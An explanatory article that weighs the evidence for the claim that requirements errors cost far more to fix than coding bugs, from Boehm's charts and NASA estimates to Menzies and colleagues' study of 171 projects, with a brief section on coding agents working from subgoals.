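# Requirements Errors as the Costliest Software Defects, and Whether AI Coding Agents Inherit the Problem

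## What a requirements error is and what "costliest" can mean

A software requirement is a statement of what software must do or what limits it must respect. "The shop refunds any item that a customer sends back within 30 days of delivery" is a requirement. Programmers usually work from a written set of requirements, called the specification. Since the 1970s, many software engineers have held that a mistake in the specification costs far more to fix than a mistake in the code, and managers have used that belief to justify heavy spending on analysis and review before programming starts. Other researchers doubt that this is generally true. The question now matters more widely because people give much of their programming to AI systems that work from written instructions.

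*SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to generally accepted knowledge in software engineering, describes a requirement at its most basic as a property that software must have to solve a real-world problem. Some requirements describe behaviour, such as the guide's banking example that an account's balance shall never be negative. Others set constraints, such as which database the programmers may use or how quickly the system must respond. Clients and users impose most requirements, and regulators sometimes add their own.

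A software team usually works out the requirements, designs the system, writes the code, tests it and puts it into operation. A "waterfall" team finishes each stage before starting the next. An "agile" team repeats the stages many times and works out each requirement just before building it. Either way, one requirement generally leads to many design decisions, and each of those leads to many decisions about code and tests, so a bad requirement that nobody catches can force people to redo all the work that followed from it.

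### Five kinds of requirements error

A requirements error is a requirement that is wrong, missing, ambiguous, contradictory or overly narrow. Suppose the owner of an online shop intends to refund anyone who sends an item back within 30 days of delivery the amount they paid, through their original payment method. An analyst who turns this policy into requirements could make any of these errors.

- Wrong: the analyst writes "30 days from the order". A customer whose parcel took three weeks to arrive now has nine days to return it.
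- Missing: the analyst never mentions discounted bundles. A customer sends back one item of three, and the programmer has to invent the amount.
- Ambiguous: "sends back within 30 days" could mean that the customer posts the parcel by day 30, or that the warehouse has it by then. Two careful programmers could build two different systems.
- Contradictory: on page 4 the analyst promises to refund postage, and on page 19 rules it out.
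- Overly narrow: the analyst writes "refund the customer's credit card", but the shop also takes bank transfers and gift vouchers.

The last example covers only some of the cases that the policy demands. A requirement can also be too narrow because it rules out acceptable solutions. *Software Requirements* (Bell and Thayer, 1976) reports a real instance from a graduate class at UCLA, where one team of students wrote requirements for a job-matching system and another team designed from them. The first team wrote that the database "shall consist of three files", though many other arrangements would have held the same data. In a list of specifiers' sins that *Object-oriented requirements* (2019) summarises, Bertrand Meyer calls this flaw overspecification, meaning that the text describes a feature of one possible solution instead of the problem. He calls a missing requirement silence.

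Missing requirements seem to be the most common requirements problem in practice, or at least the most often reported. *SWEBOK v4* lists incompleteness and ambiguity as the two main requirements problems on real projects. *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality* (2024), an industrial case study, attributes more of the reported issues to missing requirements than to any other requirements flaw. These missing requirements mostly led to incorrect code, and less often to absent features.

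An implementation bug, by contrast, is code that fails to do what a correct specification says. If the analyst writes "within 30 days" and the code refuses a return on day 30, the fault is in the code. But if the analyst writes "30 days from the order" and the code enforces exactly that, there is no implementation bug. The code will pass every test derived from the specification, and customers will still lose refunds that the owner meant them to have.

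The engineering institute IEEE (2010) made the same distinction in its standard for classifying software defects, which gives two examples. In one, a reviewer reads the requirements for a financial system and notices amounts in thousands of dollars that should be in millions. This defect entered with the requirements, and the reviewer caught it before any software ran. In the other, the requirements correctly called for a low-battery warning, but the designers left it out, and the customer discovered the omission when the battery died. The standard also uses "error" for the human mistake and "defect" for the resulting flaw, a distinction that most writers on the cost of requirements errors ignore.

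Real defects are harder to classify than the refund example suggests. Bell and Thayer reread the student designers' problem reports and labelled three problems as inconsistencies between requirements. The students had used that label for none, because they called such cases ambiguous. Bell and Thayer also warned that people often fail to notice requirements problems, or blame them on bad design or the limits of the technology. Someone could easily log a missing rule about bundles as "refund amount wrong" and count it as a programming error.

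Some changes to requirements do not correct errors. If the owner decides next spring to allow 60 days instead of 30, the original 30 was not a mistake. Boehm and Basili argued in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) that when people learn what they need by using early versions, changes that make the system more cost-effective should not count as avoidable defects. Logging such changes as defects overstates the number of requirements errors.

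### How projects record cost

To calculate what a defect cost, a project needs to know the stage where the defect was introduced, the stage where it was removed, and the hours or money spent on the repair. Many records don't include the hours or money. The core fields in the IEEE standard include the activities in which a defect was introduced and found, its severity, and whether something was wrong, missing or superfluous. None of them records repair hours, though organisations may add a field for this.

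Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, worked from unusually full logs. Developers on 171 projects noted the phase in which each defect entered, the phase in which they removed it, and the time they spent on each task, in minutes and net of interruptions. The researchers then took the whole time of the review, inspection or test that turned defects up and divided it by the number of defects:

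time to fix a defect = time spent on the task ÷ number of defects the task turned up

If three people each spend half an hour reviewing the refund design, the task takes 90 minutes. If they find and fix three defects, the method assigns 30 minutes to each. If they find only one, it assigns all 90 minutes to that defect, even if the correction was trivial. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that the method can exaggerate the time per defect when there are few defects and large overheads, such as slow test suites. They preferred it to the developers' own estimates for each fix, which left out meetings and test runs.

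Two repairs that take the same number of hours can also cost different amounts of money, because a senior engineer's hour costs more than a junior's and some repairs need travel or equipment. The software engineer Barry Boehm published the best-known chart of rising repair costs in 1981, and two of the four early sources behind it do not make clear whether their figures measure hours or money.

The cost-to-fix ratio is the cost of fixing a defect found late divided by the cost of fixing it early. If correcting the refund window takes half an hour while the owner is reading a draft and ten hours after launch, the ratio is 20. Menzies and colleagues use the term "delayed issue effect" for the claim that a defect becomes much costlier to fix the longer it stays in the system. They count a late fix as "much" costlier only if the effort at that stage exceeds the sum of the efforts at all the earlier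 stages.

A team fixes each defect only once, so in practice the ratio compares averages over different defects. In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski studied 588 requirements defects from a Bosch project to build a voltage converter for hybrid cars. Fix times are available only for the 79 defects that the main requirements review missed. Of these, the ones found earliest, during further work on the requirements, took an average of 3.4 hours each to fix, and those found in vehicle tests took 22.7, a ratio of about 7. The records for the other 509, which reviewers caught on the first pass, contain only a short explanation and a proposed correction. Those defects were probably quicker to fix, so including them in the denominator would probably raise the ratio. But the defects that survive until a vehicle test may be intricate ones that would have taken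 long to fix at any stage.

### Four claims in one word

"Requirements errors are the costliest defects" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence: they are the most common type of defect, they cost more to fix the later someone finds them, they cost more than coding errors found at the same stage, or they do the most damage once people are using the software.

These claims are easy to confuse. A popular version, which Menzies and colleagues quote from the software engineer Robert Glass, calls requirements errors "the most expensive to fix when found during production" and the cheapest to fix early on. The second half is about delay. The first half can also be read as comparing requirements errors with other defects found in production, and that comparison could be false even if delay made every defect more expensive to fix. If a requirements error and a coding bug each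 take one hour to fix early and ten hours to fix in production, delay makes the repair ten times longer whichever type of mistake it is.

The share of errors that come from requirements depends on when the errors are counted. Bell and Thayer cite an analysis of large, complex systems in which requirements errors that went unnoticed until testing accounted for at most about 12 percent of the errors found in the code. A count taken during a requirements review would look very different because there is no code yet.

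The damage a defect does in use has little to do with how long it takes to repair. Boehm and Basili cite the failure history of nine large IBM products, where roughly 90 percent of the downtime came from about 0.3 percent of the defects. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, mentions two American space failures of 1999 in which software errors cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody could repair anything by then, so there was no repair cost to enter in a cost-to-fix ratio.

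Which type of defect is "costliest" can depend on whether we compare the time to fix each defect or the total time spent on each type. In an invented example for the refund system, the team finds five requirements errors and 100 coding bugs, all during testing. Each requirements error takes 10 hours to fix, and each coding bug takes one.

| | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors | 5 | 10 | 50 |
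| Coding bugs | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Each requirements error in the table costs ten times as much to repair as a coding bug, but requirements errors are a twentieth as frequent, so in total they cost half as much. The table doesn't show how delay affects cost, because all the defects were found at the same stage. It also doesn't measure the damage a defect causes. One of the coding bugs might pay every refund twice over a holiday weekend and still take only an hour to repair.

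Which figure matters depends on the decision. A manager working out where the repair budget went needs the totals, and here most of it went on coding bugs. A manager choosing what an extra reviewer should look for cares more about how many hours each catch would save and how hard each kind of error is to find. Saving ten hours per requirements error is worthwhile if the reviewer can find one in an afternoon, but not if it takes two weeks.

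The Bosch figures do something similar among requirements errors alone. These are the three dearest kinds from the 79 late defects, with totals that come from multiplying the rounded averages by the counts:

| Kind of requirements defect | Number | Average hours each | Approximate total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 9 | 29 | 260 |
| Incomplete | 19 | 17 | 320 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 12 | 360 |

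The ranking by total hours is the exact reverse of the ranking by hours per defect. The project had only nine inconsistencies, so one bad case moves the average considerably (the worst took 86 hours and involved 16 requirements), and the exact figures deserve little weight. But Langenfeld and colleagues could truthfully call inconsistency the costliest kind of error per defect, even though incorrect requirements took more of the project's time overall.

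### Instructions to a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps to complete a task. People often give an agent a subgoal, which is one bounded piece of a larger aim, such as "write the function that decides whether a return is in time". A planner decided that the refund system should have this function, though the shop's owner never asked for it.

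In aerospace, a derived requirement is one that comes from the development team rather than an outside client. *SWEBOK v4* gives the example of an architect who decides to build a system as a chain of filters. This is a design decision to the client, but a requirement to the group that has to build one of the filters. A subgoal is likewise a requirement to the agent that receives it, and it can go wrong in the same five ways. The planner may write "from the order" where the owner meant "from delivery", or forget the bundles. An agent that notices the gap can ask the person who set the task for the missing information, but if it doesn't notice, it may write clean code for the wrong rule, as a human programmer might. It is disputed whether the old claims about cost also apply to agents.

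## The case that requirements errors cost far more to fix

Barry Boehm, who worked at the large American defence contractor TRW, did more than anyone else to spread the view that late repairs cost far more than early ones. *Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1976) surveyed the techniques then available for each stage of a software project, from requirements to maintenance, and included TRW's figures on how the cost of changes rises. IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs published similar figures in 1976 and 1977, with Bell Labs drawing its figures from Safeguard, an American missile-defence project. Boehm combined the four sets with a few others in the 1981 chart in his book *Software Engineering Economics*. Most later statements of the claim trace back to that book.

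Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, drew on about 30 million hours of work at TRW and concluded that the most important message about reliable software is to "get the errors out early". Boehm's reasons were that people make most of the errors before coding begins and that an error costs more to correct the longer it remains.

### The early figures

Boehm later summarised the evidence in a book chapter, part of which appears online as O'Reilly's *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*. The four organisations had found fairly consistently that changing software after delivery cost about 100 times as much as changing it during the requirements phase. That ratio generally held for large systems, but for small ones it was closer to 5 to 1. A half-hour correction to a draft of the refund rules would therefore take about 50 hours after launch in a large system, and two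 and a half hours in a small one.

Berry (2022), in *Programming During RE*, a set of slides on requirements engineering, redraws Boehm's chart with six stages after the requirements phase: preliminary design, detailed design, coding, integration, validation and operation. The vertical scale runs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, so each step up the page multiplies the cost. The cost rises a hundredfold over six stages if it multiplies by about 2.2 at each one, and fivefold if it multiplies by about 1.3. A fairly modest difference in the multiplier at each stage is therefore enough to separate the large projects from the small ones.

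Berry also reproduces a summary by software engineer Steve Schach, in which a fault costs 1 unit to fix during requirements work, 4 during design, 10 during coding, 30 during integration and 200 during maintenance. Boehm and others have used numbers like these to argue for thorough requirements analysis. But Schach's numbers are also a good argument for testing before release. Catching the fault during integration instead of maintenance saves 170 units, and catching it during requirements work saves only another 29.

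The early figures are limited evidence about requirements errors because they cover changes in general. A change after delivery might correct a requirement, fix a coding bug or add something the customer has just thought of. Boehm labelled the 1983 version of the chart as the cost "to fix or change software", with no separate line for requirements errors. Nobody has published the individual data points, so outsiders cannot separate the kinds of change or check how much the projects varied.

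Boehm's evidence that most errors come early has a similar problem. On large projects at TRW and IBM, requirements and design errors together outnumbered coding errors. Boehm also listed 139 types of design error and 81 types of coding error for one command-and-control system, but that list has no column for requirements and doesn't count how often each type occurred. The evidence supports checking work before coding starts, but it doesn't show how much of that checking should go to the requirements.

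### How one wrong sentence spreads

Proponents of this view cite figures and also explain why the cost should rise, with reasoning that applies to requirements errors in particular.

The argument begins with how many later decisions depend on a single requirement. McConnell points out that changing one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code in many modules, dozens of test cases and many pages of the user manual. If an analyst writes "30 days from the order" when the shop's owner meant 30 days from delivery, correcting that phrase later could require changes in all of these places.

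1. While the specification is still a draft, someone corrects one phrase.
2. A designer then decides that the system will calculate the deadline when the customer pays, and store it with the order. A correction now needs a new design too, because the system will have to learn the delivery date from the courier.
3. Programmers write a returns page, a warehouse screen and a reminder email that all read the stored deadline. Each now needs new code.
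4. Testers write cases with order dates in them. Those cases pass on the wrong rule and would fail on the right one, so the testers have to rewrite them and run them again.
5. Someone writes the help pages and trains the staff, and all of that needs redoing.
6. After launch, the database fills with wrong deadlines, and the shop has to find the customers whose refunds it wrongly refused.

At each stage people do honest, competent work that rests on the mistake. Boehm described the result in 1983 as a "large inventory" of design, code, documentation and training material that the team has to rework and then retest. As a sum:

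cost of a late fix = cost of correcting the requirement + cost of redoing all the later work that depends on it

The second term can only grow as the project adds work, and it tends to be larger for a requirements error than for a coding bug. If a programmer types "31" where the specification has "30", the designer and the manual writer never relied on the mistake, so the fix may change only one line. *Software Development's Defect Cost Increase* (2023), a poster from McConnell's consulting firm, Construx, makes the same argument using a food chain. Requirements and architecture come first, so defects in them can contaminate the most work.

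The sum shows why the cost would rise but not by how much, so "potential" is the right word. For a ratio of 100, the dependent work must cost 99 times as much to redo as the requirement cost to correct. That is easy to believe of the return deadline but hard to believe of a requirement that the "Refund" button be green. The sum also explains why Boehm found a much smaller rise for small projects. A small program has less design, fewer tests and perhaps no manual, so there is less to redo.

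Dependent work can also become harder to separate from the defect as time passes. McConnell gives the example of a team, supposedly 30 days from shipping, that builds its printing feature on top of the code that draws the screen. Three months later the product still hasn't shipped, the early users dislike the printing, and the two parts are so entangled that separating them is slow and risky. The mistake in that example was a design shortcut, but developers can build new code around a bad requirement in the same way, so a correction that would have been simple a week after coding may no longer be simple after twelve weeks.

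Users' workarounds also make a late fix harder. In *Software Engineering*, an update of the 1976 survey, Boehm (1979) observed that once a system is in operation, however unsuitable, people develop ways of working around its deficiencies, and these habits are very hard to undo. If staff at the shop start keeping a private spreadsheet of true delivery dates, whoever corrects the software will also have to deal with the spreadsheet.

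This would apply to any early mistake, but on Boehm's account requirements errors are also especially easy to miss. Some are simple omissions or errors, but he thought the more frequent problem was ambiguous wording that looks definite, so that nobody discovers the double meaning until much later. One of his examples is "The system shall provide real-time response to status queries." Everyone can agree to that, but a customer who needed every answer within a second would immediately object to the suggested replacement, which sets limits of 2 seconds, 10 seconds and 2 minutes for three types of query. Boehm therefore advised asking whether anyone could test each requirement.

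Teams often skipped this step. In a 1979 article, Boehm drew on 50 term papers that students at the University of Southern California had written about recent software projects in the Los Angeles area. One paper described a design review that took weeks and still left in untestable phrases such as "appropriate response". The papers reported about as many good project experiences as bad, so they don't show that most specifications were poor. Boehm also described an order-processing project that had spent too little effort on defining what the system should do. Although the programmers did what he called a "beautiful job" of structured programming, the finished system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the manual procedure it replaced.

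### What the advice was

This position does not require the customer to sign a complete specification before anyone writes code, a demand Boehm rejected in 1979. He argued that a team that froze its specification would generally fail, because requirements are too volatile. At IBM's Santa Teresa software group, which wrote about a million instructions a year to requirements that IBM itself set, the requirements of an average project changed by 25 percent during development. By 1983 Boehm was recommending early prototypes to find out what users need, and cited an experiment across several projects in which combining specification with prototyping worked better than either alone.

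In 2001, McConnell similarly advised involving users early, showing them a throwaway prototype, or delivering a small part of the system and revising it before building more. McConnell also replied to the claim that costs no longer rise this way under agile methods, arguing that code, tests and manuals depend on requirements whether a team builds everything at once or in many small releases. Small releases let users see a mistake sooner, before as much work depends on it, but they do not remove the dependence.

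A little evidence from an agile project supports McConnell. In 2002 Elssamadisy and Schalliol described a team of 50 people who spent three years on a 500,000-line system using Extreme Programming, an agile method whose supporters hoped to keep late changes cheap. They reported that rework became increasingly expensive as the system grew. Their account is one team's recollection, without figures that anyone can check, and the project was far larger than most agile teams of the time would have attempted.

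McConnell quotes a rule of thumb from the consultant Capers Jones that each hour of early technical review saves three to ten hours of repair. That would be a reason to review requirements even if users will correct them later anyway. The ratio is much smaller than a hundredfold, but it is more useful to a manager because it averages the saving over all the hours that reviewers spend, including those in which they find nothing. Jones's rule covers reviews of designs as well as requirements.

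### From "100 times" to "often 100 times"

In 1988 Boehm and Philip Papaccio published a cost ratio of 50 to 200, which McConnell called the highest in print but described in two different ways. In the 2001 article, he applied it to requirements defects that reach the field, compared with defects corrected close to where they arose. *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs* applies it to any error made early in a project, "for example during requirements specification or architecture", and corrected late in the project. Only the second description could cover a flawed design that testers catch before release.

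McConnell's own rule of thumb was lower, at 10 to 100 times. According to Construx's poster, removing requirements and architecture errors before detailed construction cuts rework costs by 90 to 99 percent compared with correcting them in system test or after release. These percentages should not count as a second piece of evidence, because they restate the same range. A repair that costs a tenth to a hundredth as much saves 90 to 99 percent.

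Boehm stated the hundredfold ratio without qualification in 1987, but he and Victor Basili softened it in 2001. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, they wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than doing so during requirements and design. They added "often" for two reasons. The factor was closer to 5 for small, non-critical systems, and they concluded that teams could build these less formally, by continuous prototyping, as long as they still tried to get things right early. Good architecture could also greatly reduce the factor, even for large critical systems, by confining most fixes to small, self-contained modules. They cited CCPDS-R, a system of a million lines, as an example.

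Both qualifications fit the account of how errors spread. If the shop's programmers put the return deadline in one module that the rest of the system uses, they can correct the rule in one place. They still have to obtain the delivery dates and rewrite the tests and help pages, but the returns page, the warehouse screen and the email need no new code. Architecture helps most with changes the architect foresaw, and it would help less if the owner turned out to have wanted exchanges instead of refunds.

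Boehm and Basili's ratio, like the 1981 chart, covers software problems of every kind. Their baseline combines requirements with design, so the ratio cannot show what a team gains by catching an error in the specification rather than the design. They gave the ratios without the project data behind them.

Boehm and Basili addressed requirements errors more directly when they discussed rework. Projects at the time spent about 40 to 50 percent of their effort on avoidable rework, and about 80 percent of that came from 20 percent of the defects. They named two major sources: hastily specified requirements, and designs that covered only the normal case, so that accommodating unusual cases later broke the architecture, design and code. For the refund system, the normal case is one full-price item paid for by card. A team that builds for this case and then learns about bundles, gift vouchers and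 bank transfers may have to change how the system records payments. Missing and overly narrow requirements like those in the refund example may be expensive to fix because they undermine decisions that the whole system depends on.

### Later figures from industry

Hughes Aircraft provides some of the most relevant evidence, because the comparison is specifically about requirements defects. McConnell cites a 1998 report by Willis and colleagues in which the average requirements defect took 10 times as much effort to correct during system testing as during requirements analysis. The report's tables summarise more than 66,000 defects of all kinds from several projects, by the phases in which they were introduced and removed. Parts of the tables are hard to read, and the individual records are not available.

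The tenfold rise at Hughes is close to the ratio of about 7 in the Bosch project. Both figures cover repairs made before release, so neither rules out a ratio of 100 after delivery. But both are well below the fortyfold rise in cost that one widely copied version of Boehm's chart shows by acceptance testing.

Baziuk reported in 1995 that at the telecommunications company Nortel, patching software in the field cost far more than repairing it during system test, with costs rising exponentially. Because the code already exists by system test, the comparison supports catching defects of any kind before release but has little bearing on whether to catch requirements errors before coding. In 2007 Reifer also reported an exponential rise, at 19 organisations with the top rating for disciplined software processes, but that result seems to be based on survey answers rather than repair logs.

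### NASA's estimates

The largest estimates come from the space industry. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates that a requirements error that costs 1 unit to fix during the requirements phase would cost 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during building, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. These estimates are for systems that combine hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite.

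A range from 29 to 1,500 is very wide, and it reflects a disagreement between three methods more than a spread among projects. iSYSTEM's *How much do embedded systems development errors actually cost?*, a tool vendor's blog post, reproduces the results of each method separately:

| Stage of repair | Calculated from the cost of each phase | Hardware errors on an aircraft | Model of a satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
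| Requirements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 8 | 3–4 | 4 |
| Build | 16 | 13–16 | 7 |
| Test | 21 | 61–78 | 28 |
| Operations | 29 | 157–186 | 1,615 |

For the first column, the researchers used the cost of each phase of a finished project to calculate what a correction at each stage would cost. The factor rises by between 5 and 8 from each stage to the next. This increase is nearly linear, as we would expect if each stage added a similar amount of work to redo.

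The second column comes from a twenty-year aircraft project. The researchers examined actual errors, including when they occurred and what they cost to fix, but only in hardware. Much of the steep rise may come from having to remake physical parts. Correcting a wrongly specified bracket that has reached the test aircraft requires a new part as well as a new drawing, whereas a programmer can copy corrected software at almost no cost.

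The third column comes from a computer model of a communications satellite that had never been built. The famous figure of more than 1,500 comes from this model and describes a repair that rarely happens, because operators do not usually service satellites in orbit. Without the last row, the model gives a factor of 28, close to the 21 in the first column. In the model, errors that affected neighbouring subsystems cost dramatically more to fix than errors confined to one, which adds to McConnell's mechanism.

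iSYSTEM's description therefore implies that none of the three columns is based on measurements of how long it took to fix errors in software requirements. The study strongly supports taking requirements seriously when building a spacecraft, but it provides almost no basis for expecting a factor of 1,500, or even 150, for a shop's refund system.

### What the experts reported

In 2002 Shull and colleagues reviewed the literature and held online workshops where industry experts compared their experience of defects. For large projects, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 1:137 and 1:117 between the cost of fixing a defect early in a project and the cost of fixing one after delivery. These are the only later figures here that directly match Boehm's claim, made a quarter of a century earlier, of about a hundredfold increase for large projects after delivery, and both companies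 had good reason to know their own costs. But the participants supplied no raw data, and their ratios covered defects in general, so it is impossible to tell whether requirements errors raised the averages or whether any defect that reached a customer was expensive because of the work needed to ship a correction.

Shull and colleagues also reported figures from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where Stecklein worked. Certain kinds of non-critical defect took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late, a ratio of 1.25. So little other work rested on these defects that delaying the fix made little difference.

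## The case that the multiplier is not a general law

Many articles about the cost of late repairs cite the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" instead of Boehm. The institute supposedly found that correcting an error costs 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Laurent Bossavit, a software developer, looked for the study behind those ratios and did not find one. He questions the usual evidence for rising repair costs in the essay *Diseased disciplines* and the book *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*.

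### A ratio from a training course

Bossavit traced the ratios to Roger Pressman's *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach*, a textbook that has sold more than 3 million copies. Pressman wrote that they came from actual cost data on large projects, but the only source he gave was the notes from a 1981 IBM course called "Implementing Software Inspections". The institute, which was in Los Angeles, ran training courses and was not a research body. Bossavit guesses that an instructor showed the class some figures, possibly from somewhere else, and that Pressman repeated them. Bossavit found no project data behind the notes, and any that existed would date from 1981 or earlier.

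Later writers dropped the words "course notes" and cited the ratios as coming from an IBM report. Some also garbled the numbers. In a 2006 web article, Mukesh Soni wrote that an error found after release costs up to 100 times more to fix than one found in the maintenance phase. Maintenance happens after release, so the comparison makes no sense, but Bossavit found the same phrase on about 130 web pages and in nine scholarly works. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that checks programs for errors mathematically, still credits the institute with having "documented" the 60-to-100 figure and calls it the canonical economic argument for finding bugs during development.

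Pressman's ratios would reveal little about requirements errors even if good data supported them. They cover errors of every kind and start from the design stage, so they leave out whatever a team gains by catching a mistake in the requirements. *Why I don't Myth the Old Days* (2023), a blog post on software security, defends the ratio as a product of a completely different era of software development. That defense may be fair for IBM's instructor, but Pressman added a footnote saying that the figures "remain applicable in a modern context".

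The NASA report by Stecklein and colleagues, which estimated multipliers of up to 1,500 for spacecraft, also relied on weak sources in its review of earlier work. It listed nine studies of how the cost of errors grows, but Menzies and colleagues checked them and found that only Boehm's 1981 book was based on data from real projects. Four were examples with invented figures, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and one extrapolated from the number of defects in a single project. Another gave no source for its ratio of 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000, and the last had no entry in the bibliography. This criticism doesn't apply to NASA's own three estimates, which used other methods, but they no longer have the support of nine earlier studies.

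The wider literature is hardly more independent. Menzies and colleagues found that four popular works that relied on Boehm's book had been cited more than 14,500 times in total. They did find a few other sources with project data, including the reports from Hughes Aircraft and Nortel. The Hughes tables seem to show that repair effort does not always rise from one phase to the next.

The claim could still be true despite being badly cited. Better evidence comes from measuring how long people took to fix defects at each stage.

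### What 171 projects recorded

Menzies and colleagues took their data from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which developed the Team Software Process. Developers who use this process plan their own tasks and time them with a stopwatch tool. Before colleagues inspect their work, they check it against a list of the mistakes they tend to make. A trained coach helps each team and checks its records. By November 2014 the institute's database held 47,376 logged defects from 212 projects, the earliest completed in 2006. The researchers excluded 41 projects with too few defects. The remaining 171 came mostly from the United States and Mexico and included banking systems, shopping sites, medical devices and engineering design tools.

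The researchers calculated a time for each fix, grouped the defects by the phase in which each entered and the phase in which it was removed, and reported only groups of 30 or more. If delay makes repairs harder, defects that entered in the same phase should take longer to fix the later they are removed.

To decide which differences were real, the researchers used a ranking procedure called Scott-Knott. It takes a set of groups and looks for the split that leaves the two halves furthest from the overall average:

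score = (share of groups in half A) × (average of A − overall average)² + (share of groups in half B) × (average of B − overall average)²

Defects that entered during project planning, for example, took a median of 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review, 11 in a design inspection and 24 in unit testing, where programmers test small pieces of code separately. If we apply the formula to just those three medians, a split between 8 and 11 scores about 20 and a split between 11 and 24 about 47, so the procedure would separate unit testing from the other two.

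A split also had to pass two checks. Resampling the data many times had to show a difference with 99 percent confidence, and a randomly chosen fix from the slower half had to take longer than one from the faster half at least 60 percent of the time. If a split failed either check, every group in the set received the same rank.

Planning defects were the only set with a statistically significant difference between early and late repairs. Fixes in unit testing formed a separate rank and took three times as long as fixes in the requirements review. The researchers found no such difference for defects introduced before the project, in the requirements, in the design or in the code.

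Menzies and colleagues report that fix times for the earliest defects, those present before the team began its own work, rose by a factor of 2.16 to 4.37 by integration testing, when developers combine their code with other people's. Their tables show a smaller rise, of 1.5 times for the median defect and about 2 times at the 90th percentile (a defect slower to fix than nine-tenths of the others). They contrast their result with rises of 37 to 250 times in the classic charts, but the two charts they reproduce show about 40 and 100. The figures 37 and 250 appear in NASA's list of studies, where one belongs to the source without a bibliography entry and the other to an invented example. A fairer comparison is between a rise of 2 to 4 times and one of 40 to 100, which is still a very large gap.

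### Requirements defects in the same records

The results for defects that entered during requirements work matter most here:

| Where the team removed the defect | Median minutes to fix | Minutes at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Requirements inspection | 12 | 40 |
| Design review | 10 | 34 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
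| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

Fix times stay flat or fall slightly up to unit testing. In integration and system testing, the median fix took roughly two to two and a half times as long as in the first review. The ranking procedure did not separate these groups from the rest, so Menzies and colleagues treat the difference as possible noise. But in system testing the gap between the quickest quarter of fixes and the slowest quarter was 108 minutes, and a real doubling could easily go undetected in data that variable. A fortyfold rise would be hard to miss, because it would put the median fix at almost nine hours.

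Their test for the delayed issue effect is also demanding, because a late fix must take more effort than fixes at all the earlier stages combined. Schach's series of 1, 4, 10, 30 and 200 passes this test at every stage. NASA's estimate of 1, 8, 16, 21 and 29, based on the cost of each project phase, fails it from testing onwards, because 21 is less than 1 + 8 + 16. A project could therefore have no delayed issue effect by this definition and still pay 29 times as much for its latest fixes as for its earliest.

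These results contradict what people in the field believe. Menzies and colleagues asked professional developers how far they agreed with 11 supposed laws of software engineering. The developers agreed most with Robert Glass's statement that requirements errors are the most expensive to fix in production, which was the only one with a median score of 5 out of 5. Researchers who helped choose papers for two leading conferences ranked it second. Only 16 developers and 30 researchers scored the statement. Some researchers who disagreed with it said that changing requirements can be expensive, but that the cost depends on the team's process and how adaptable the architecture is.

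Greg Wilson, who had taught students the rising curve for more than twenty years, changed his mind after reading the paper by Menzies and colleagues. In a 2021 review, he wrote that all four undergraduate textbooks he still owned taught the exponential rise.

### Which projects the result covers

Every team in the sample used the Team Software Process, whose main purpose is to reduce risk. The teams removed 44 percent of their defects before coding, and the study has no comparison group that used other methods. Late repairs may have stayed easy because careful early reviews had already caught the worst mistakes. Menzies and colleagues argue that the process mostly improves record-keeping and doesn't change a project much, but they do not claim that their findings apply to teams that work differently. They also disclose that two of them worked for the institute that promotes the process.

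Most of the projects were small and short. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days, and the median size was about 4,200 lines of code among projects that counted them. In a project that short, a requirement from the first week reaches system testing within about two months, before people have built much on top of it. Boehm expected a ratio of only about 5 for small systems. The largest project in the sample had about 88,000 lines, so the data are not evidence against his figure for systems many times that size.

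Many of the teams did no requirements work of their own. Of the 148 projects for which the paper gives a starting phase, only 67 began with requirements. The others started from a design stage, using existing requirements.

The records also include many trivial defects. Any change needed to correct finished work counted as a defect, including a typing error noticed in a review, and about a quarter of all fixes were to documentation. A spelling mistake in the refund rules takes a minute to correct whenever someone notices it. If many of the requirements defects were like this, they would keep the median low and hide a steep rise in correction time for the few mistakes that affect the whole system.

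The researchers did not take severity into account. They point out that common expensive outliers would show up in the upper percentiles, but their tables stop at the 90th percentile, so a small number of disastrous defects could sit above it unseen. They also could not check whether the effect held for particular kinds of project, such as medical devices, because their two largest subsets contained only 17 and 12 projects.

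The biggest gap is that the records stop at delivery. Menzies and colleagues answer that the classic charts already rise 40- or 100-fold before delivery, so their data should show at least the start of that rise. This is a good argument against the classic curve, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump at release, when the team has to ship an update, correct live data and deal with customers who have already lost money.

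### Why late repairs might be cheap

Menzies and colleagues offer five possible explanations, which they describe as hypotheses for others to test.

- The effect may be a relic of the 1970s, when programmers worked with punch cards.
- It may come and go. The paper cites five sources that report it and three that do not.
- It may occur only in very large systems.
- Modern ways of working, which encourage teams to revise older parts of a system, may have reduced it.
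- Modern tools, which make large reorganisations of code easier, may have done the same.

Any of the five explanations could account for the result, because the projects were modern and mostly small, and the teams worked carefully with up-to-date tools.

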